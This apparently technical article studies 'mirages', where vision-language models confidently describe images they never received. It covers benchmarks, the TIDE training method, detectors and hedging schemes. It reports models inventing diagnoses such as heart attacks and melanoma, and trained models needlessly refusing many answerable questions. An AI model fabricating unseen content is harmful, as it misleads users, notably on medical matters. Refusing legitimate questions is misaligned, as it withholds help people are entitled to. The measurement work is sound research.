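Looking again doesn't help when there is no image. An upload can fail, or a program can drop the attachment, so that the model receives only the question. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) use that word for a reply that describes an image the model never received and shows no sign of doubt. They distinguish it from hallucination, in which a model adds false details to a real input. A mirage can contain the right answer, because the answers to some questions about pictures are easy to guess.

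Asadi and colleagues' test, Phantom-0, consists of 200 open-ended questions in 20 categories, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" The model receives no image and no hint that one is missing. Models from 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. Adding instructions of the kind that evaluations commonly use raised the rate for most models to between 90% and 100%.

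Models can invent alarming diagnoses when an image is missing. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of medical image, 200 times per kind, without providing any images. "Normal" was among its most common findings, but it reported diseases more often overall, including heart attacks and melanoma.

Accuracy scores can hide this behaviour. Across six benchmarks, four models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy when the images were missing. Chance explains part of that. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 got 48% of the questions right without the images and 76% with them, while picking at random among four options would have scored 25%.

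Newer models behave similarly. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* reports how five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, responded to about 4,750 questions with the images removed. On average, about 61% of the replies were substantive answers, 23% pointed out that the image was missing and 16% were empty. Nearly all the empty replies came from GPT-5.5. The models pointed out the missing image in 49% of questions about text in photographs, but in almost none of the multiple-choice questions about microscopy. Models may be more likely to pick an answer when they are given a list of options.

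Developers' own documents are harder to interpret. The vision section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tests safety refusal by measuring responses to disallowed requests that combine text and images. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) quotes two Stanford researchers complaining that the card gives "barely any details" about its internal hallucination benchmark, not even the number of items.

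Anthropic runs a more relevant test, with prompts that refer to missing context. According to *Anthropic Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, fewer hallucinations* (2026), Opus 4.7 scored 91.8% and Claude Mythos Preview 93.8%. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the Mythos results, reports 80.8% for Sonnet 4.6 and says higher is better. Both sources are secondary, and the missing context may be a document rather than an image, so the scores aren't comparable with Phantom-0's.

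### Training with blank and wrong images

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* traces mirages to the usual training loss. Let $Q$ be the question, $V$ the image and $A$ the answer. The best model that ignores the image has a higher loss than the best model that uses it, and the difference is

$$H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V) = I(A; V \mid Q)$$

Here $H$ measures uncertainty about the answer, and $I$ is the information that the image adds once the question is known. Suppose carrots are orange in 95% of training photographs and purple in the rest. If the colour is always clear from the picture, then on questions about carrot colour, a model that ignores the picture has an average loss only 0.20 higher than one that uses it fully. If the colours were evenly split, the difference would be 0.69. Ordinary training data also contains no blank or mismatched images, so the loss never directly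 penalises what a model says about them.

The paper's method, TIDE, has two stages. The first trains only the projector between the vision encoder and the language model. For each question, it compares a text vector $t$ with the vectors $u_0, \dots, u_4$ of five candidate images, of which $u_0$ belongs to the question:

$$\mathcal{L}_1 = -\log \frac{e^{\cos(t, u_0)/0.2}}{\sum_{k=0}^{4} e^{\cos(t, u_k)/0.2}}$$

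The loss is 1.61 if all five images match the question equally well, and it falls as the correct image matches better than the others. This stage doesn't use the answers.

The second stage freezes the projector and fine-tunes the language model with LoRA adapters. Each of 3,000 questions appears four times:

| Image shown | Target reply |
|---|---|
| The question's own image | The answer |
| An all-black image | The image is blank |
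| A wrong image from the same domain, such as another chest X-ray | The image does not show what the question asks about |
| A wrong image from a different domain | The same refusal |

The question is worded the same way in all four versions, so the model has to use the image to decide whether to answer. Three quarters of the targets are refusals, compared with about a quarter in InBoL's first stage. However, the paper reports that changing the sampling ratio had little effect.

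The second stage produces most of the reduction in mirages. In one run of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the mirage rate on blank and wrong images fell from 45.0% to 15.2% with the second stage alone and to 14.4% with both stages. The first stage alone raised it to 72.6%. The paper also proves that a related loss, which compares the probabilities of the answer given different images, can't reach its minimum if the model ignores the image. This proof doesn't explain TIDE's success, because when the researchers trained with that loss in an earlier study, mirages stayed near their original level.

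### Fewer mirages and more needless refusals

A GPT-5.5 judge identifies mirages by reading the question, a caption of the image the model received, and the reply. It counts the reply as a mirage unless the reply points out the problem or describes the actual image. A reply that describes the absent subject as present always counts as a mirage. The judge needs the caption because it can't recognise a correct description of the wrong image from the reply alone.

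The judge overcounts mirages. On a sample of development replies weighted to represent the full set, it flagged mirages in 39.0%, while human annotators found them in 24.6%. But the annotators also found a large drop, from 39.4% before training to 11.8% after, so the result doesn't depend on the judge's errors.

The main test has 1,000 questions from ten domains, including radiology, pathology, documents and video frames, each shown with four images. These are the averages for four training runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

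| Image shown | Outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | Mirage | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong, different domain | Mirage | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong, same domain | Mirage | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Correct | Declined | 2.6% | 14.8% |

The model learned to reject blank images almost perfectly, but when given the wrong chest X-ray, it still described the image in many cases. Rejecting a wrong X-ray requires detecting that a particular finding is missing, which is closer to the problem of the absent birthday cake.

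TIDE reduced mirages in all 15 training runs, which covered ten open models. Its cost varied much more:

| Model | Mirages before | Mirages after | Declined with correct image, after | Accuracy with correct image, before | Accuracy with correct image, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, four runs | 45.0% | 9.4% | 14.8% | 47.0% | 49.1% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 76.0% | 16.5% | 2.6% | 55.8% | 54.6% |
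| InternVL3-8B, first run | 70.7% | 13.5% | 6.2% | 52.9% | 49.6% |
| InternVL3-8B, second run | 70.7% | 2.9% | 44.3% | 52.9% | 35.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B, first run | 60.3% | 13.4% | 5.2% | 49.8% | 52.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B, second run | 60.3% | 5.4% | 22.3% | 49.8% | 45.3% |

The two InternVL3 runs differed only in their random seed, but one declined 6% of the questions shown with the correct image and the other 44%, so a developer can't rely on a single run. Much of the variation between runs seems to be in how readily the model declines. In one Qwen run, lowering the score of the first refusal token after training reduced needless refusals from 29.2% to 10.0% but raised mirages from about 6% to 10.3%. Larger models started with a smaller problem. Qwen2.5-VL-72B's mirage rate fell from 28.1% to 10.1%, and it declined 4.6% of questions with the correct image.

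Missing and mismatched images are probably rare in ordinary use. If they accounted for one question in 100, a model that declined all of them but also wrongly declined 14.8% of the other questions would be right in only about 6% of its refusals. With a false abstention rate of 4.6%, it would be right in about 18%.

### Checking for a mirage before replying

A separate detector can withhold unsupported answers without retraining the vision-language model. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tracks how well the question matches the image patches across the layers of a frozen CLIP encoder. Across 14 models, the method cut mirage rates from 57.3–75.0% to 7.5%. It classified images as related, unrelated, or blank or noisy with 83.5% accuracy.

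Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (*Mirage Probes*, 2026) instead look for the signal inside the vision-language model. They label each reply by comparing it with the model's reply to the same question without the image, then train probes to predict that label. The label is only a proxy, since a model may read the image properly and still give the answer it would have guessed without it.

In the TIDE experiments, a detector based on SigLIP, another pair of image and text encoders, matched the trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mirage rate of 6.0%. It declined 25.8% of questions with the correct image, compared with 29.2% for the trained model. The system with the detector answered 38.4% correctly, compared with 45.4% for the trained model, because a detector, like ReFrain, can't improve an answer. The untrained model without a detector answered 55.2% correctly, so both approaches substantially reduced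 accuracy in this run.

Prompting caused more needless refusals. An instruction to abstain reduced mirages to 7.0% but made the model decline 38.0% of the questions shown with the correct image. Asking it to check for support first reduced mirages to 0.8% but raised needless refusals to 71.4%.

### Which refusals transfer

The clearest evidence on transfer comes from retraining Qwen2.5-VL-7B on different examples with the same second-stage recipe. The first three results columns show mirage rates for each kind of image.

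| Training examples | Blank | Wrong, same domain | Wrong, different domain | Declined with correct image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% |
| Answers only | 100.0% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0.0% |
| Answers and blank images | 0.0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0.0% |
| Answers and wrong images from the same domain | 62.4% | 25.4% | 5.0% | 10.8% |
| All four versions | 0.0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% |
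| Unanswerable questions about correct images | 91.2% | 72.0% | 68.8% | 0.4% |
| LRV-Instruction | 82.2% | 73.2% | 66.4% | 1.4% |

Training only on answers made mirages almost universal. This directly supports part of He and Chen's hypothesis that instruction tuning makes models answer regardless of the evidence. Learning to reject blank images did not help models reject wrong ones, but learning to reject wrong images from the same domain carried over well to wrong images from other domains.

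The row for unanswerable questions shows the generic-refusal control, which kept the refusals but replaced the blank and wrong images with unanswerable questions about the correct image. Two more runs gave similar results. The questions came from 36 templates, and the model apparently learned to recognise their wording. It tried to answer for 37% to 42% of the blank and wrong images in the three document domains, where the test questions resembled the templates, but for at least 95% in the other seven domains.

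This shows that refusal training doesn't automatically teach a model to check the image, but it doesn't rule out transfer from better data. A model could solve the control from the question alone, whereas it needs the image to solve Chandu and colleagues' matched pairs. Training on those pairs and testing with missing images would be a fairer comparison.

The wrong images didn't have to be especially similar to the correct ones. In the run shown above, two random wrong images per question worked as well as the selected ones, although accuracy with the correct image was 3.4 points lower. In two other runs, mirages were less than two points more common with random images.

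### New domains and other benchmarks

To test transfer to new domains, the researchers retrained the second stage ten times, each time leaving one domain out of the training data, and repeated this with three seeds. The average mirage rate on the omitted domain was 9.0%, compared with 45.0% for the untrained model and 8.5% for the model trained on all ten domains.

The average combines very different results. On infographics, the mirage rate fell from 29.0% to 0.7%. On one chest X-ray dataset it fell only from 29.3% to 20.8%, probably because chest X-rays look much alike. On PathVQA, a pathology dataset, it fell from 28.0% to 8.9%, but the model also declined to answer 59.3% of the questions shown with the correct slide. A low mirage rate in an unfamiliar domain can therefore come from refusing most questions.

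Transfer had smaller side effects on MMStar, a multiple-choice benchmark for which the researchers used different rules to choose the wrong images. For one trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, mirages fell from 38.0% to 5.2%, accuracy was almost unchanged at 56.7%, and needless refusals rose from 0.7% to 2.7%.

The same model did less well on HallusionBench, a set of yes/no questions about illusions and edited figures. After training, its abstention rate on the questions with images rose from 0.1% to 4.0%. When it answered yes or no, its accuracy fell from 71.4% to 65.5%. These figures come from one run and a fixed rule for reading the replies. The benchmark's official GPT-4 grading shows no clear loss, with overall accuracy at 56.2% before training and 56.7% after.

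The official score could mask a loss on the questions with images, because it also includes 178 questions without images, on which the benchmark counts an uncertain reply as correct. The trained model declined 80 of these, while the untrained model declined none. This suggests that training on black images transfers partly to questions where the image is missing.

Blurred images test whether a model declines to answer when details are unreadable. As the researchers blurred the correct images, refusals after second-stage training rose from 22.2% to 74.8%, although the training data contained no deliberately blurred images. This increase shows that the model is sensitive to blur, but not whether it declines only the questions that the blur has made unanswerable. Visual-Idk's models also declined to answer for most blurred and medical images, whereas Rep2Act transferred poorly to tables, diagrams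 and edited photographs.

### Yes/no questions and free descriptions

All these tests ask a specific question, but a person may instead ask for a description of the refrigerator, leaving the model to choose which objects to mention. Two older measures test these tasks separately. One of them, POPE, asks questions such as "Is there a cake in the image?" about equal numbers of present and absent objects. It chooses the absent objects in one of three ways: at random, from the most common objects in the dataset, or from objects that often appear alongside the visible ones. The scores are accuracy, F1 and the share of "yes" replies.

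CHAIR checks the objects named in a caption against a list of what the image contains. It reports two figures:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{invented object mentions}}{\text{all object mentions}}, \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with an invented object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

The standard version of CHAIR recognises 80 kinds of object from COCO and their synonyms. Suppose a model writes that the refrigerator holds baby carrots, eggs and a birthday cake, when it holds only the carrots. CHAIR recognises the refrigerator, the carrots and the cake, so it counts one of three mentions as invented. It misses the eggs because they aren't among the 80 kinds, and it would also miss an invented yogurt flavour.

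The effect of abstention training on POPE scores ranges from clear gains with LRV-Instruction to almost no change with Rep2Act. Most before-and-after results for captions come from methods that target hallucination in general, such as mDPO.

Better answers to yes/no questions don't guarantee better descriptions. In Liu, Song and colleagues' comparison, the model trained with SymMPO answered AMBER's questions more accurately than the one trained with plain DPO, but more of its descriptions included objects that weren't in the image.

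One reason is that a model can improve on POPE by becoming more likely to say "no", as LLaVA-1.5 did after training on IDK-Instructions. Writing a caption doesn't involve answering yes or no, so this change may not affect captions. POPE also names the object, which prompts the model to check for it. In a description, the model generates the name itself, and language priors can lead it to write "eggs" after "milk" even if the image shows no eggs.

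Longer captions are also more likely to contain an invention. If each mention independently has a 5% chance of being invented, a caption with five mentions has a 23% chance of containing at least one invention, and a caption with ten has a 40% chance. Training that shortens descriptions therefore lowers CHAIR$_s$ even if the model recognises images no more accurately. TIDE could have this effect because its target answers are very short. When asked about the type of drink in one picture, the untrained model described three bottles of beer, while the trained model replied only "beer".

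### Marking one detail as uncertain

A model that declines to describe the refrigerator because one label is unreadable is over-abstaining. A better description states what is clear and expresses doubt only about that label: "Three yogurts stand on the blueberries. The large one is Fage, but I can't make out the flavour of one of the small ones."

For each detail, the model can make a plain statement, add a hedge or leave the detail out. Suppose a plain statement scores 1 if it is right and −4 if it is wrong, a hedged one scores 0.5 or −1, and an omission scores 0. If $p$ is the chance that the detail is right, the expected scores are

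$$\text{plain: } 5p - 4, \qquad \text{hedged: } 1.5p - 1, \qquad \text{omitted: } 0$$

The model should then make a plain statement when $p$ is above 0.86, hedge when it is between 0.67 and 0.86, and omit the guess when it is below 0.67. When it omits a guess about a detail the person is likely to need, such as an ingredient for someone with an allergy, it should say that the detail is unreadable.

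Preference pairs can teach this choice if the two descriptions differ in only one detail. For example, the preferred description of a yogurt says that the flavour is unreadable, and the rejected one says "strawberry". The log-probabilities of the identical text before that detail cancel in the DPO loss, so training acts on the detail and the words after it. A second photograph, with the strawberry label visible and the preference reversed, keeps the model from hedging about every yogurt. Zhang, Liu and colleagues' video experiments support using hedged targets for questions, but the approach needs to be tested separately on descriptions.

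CHAIR isn't suited to that test because it matches words regardless of how the sentence uses them. It counts "there may be a cake" and even "I see no cake" as mentions of a cake. A better evaluation would split each description into claims and check each against the image. It would count false claims stated without a hedge, hedges about clearly visible details, and visible objects the description omits.
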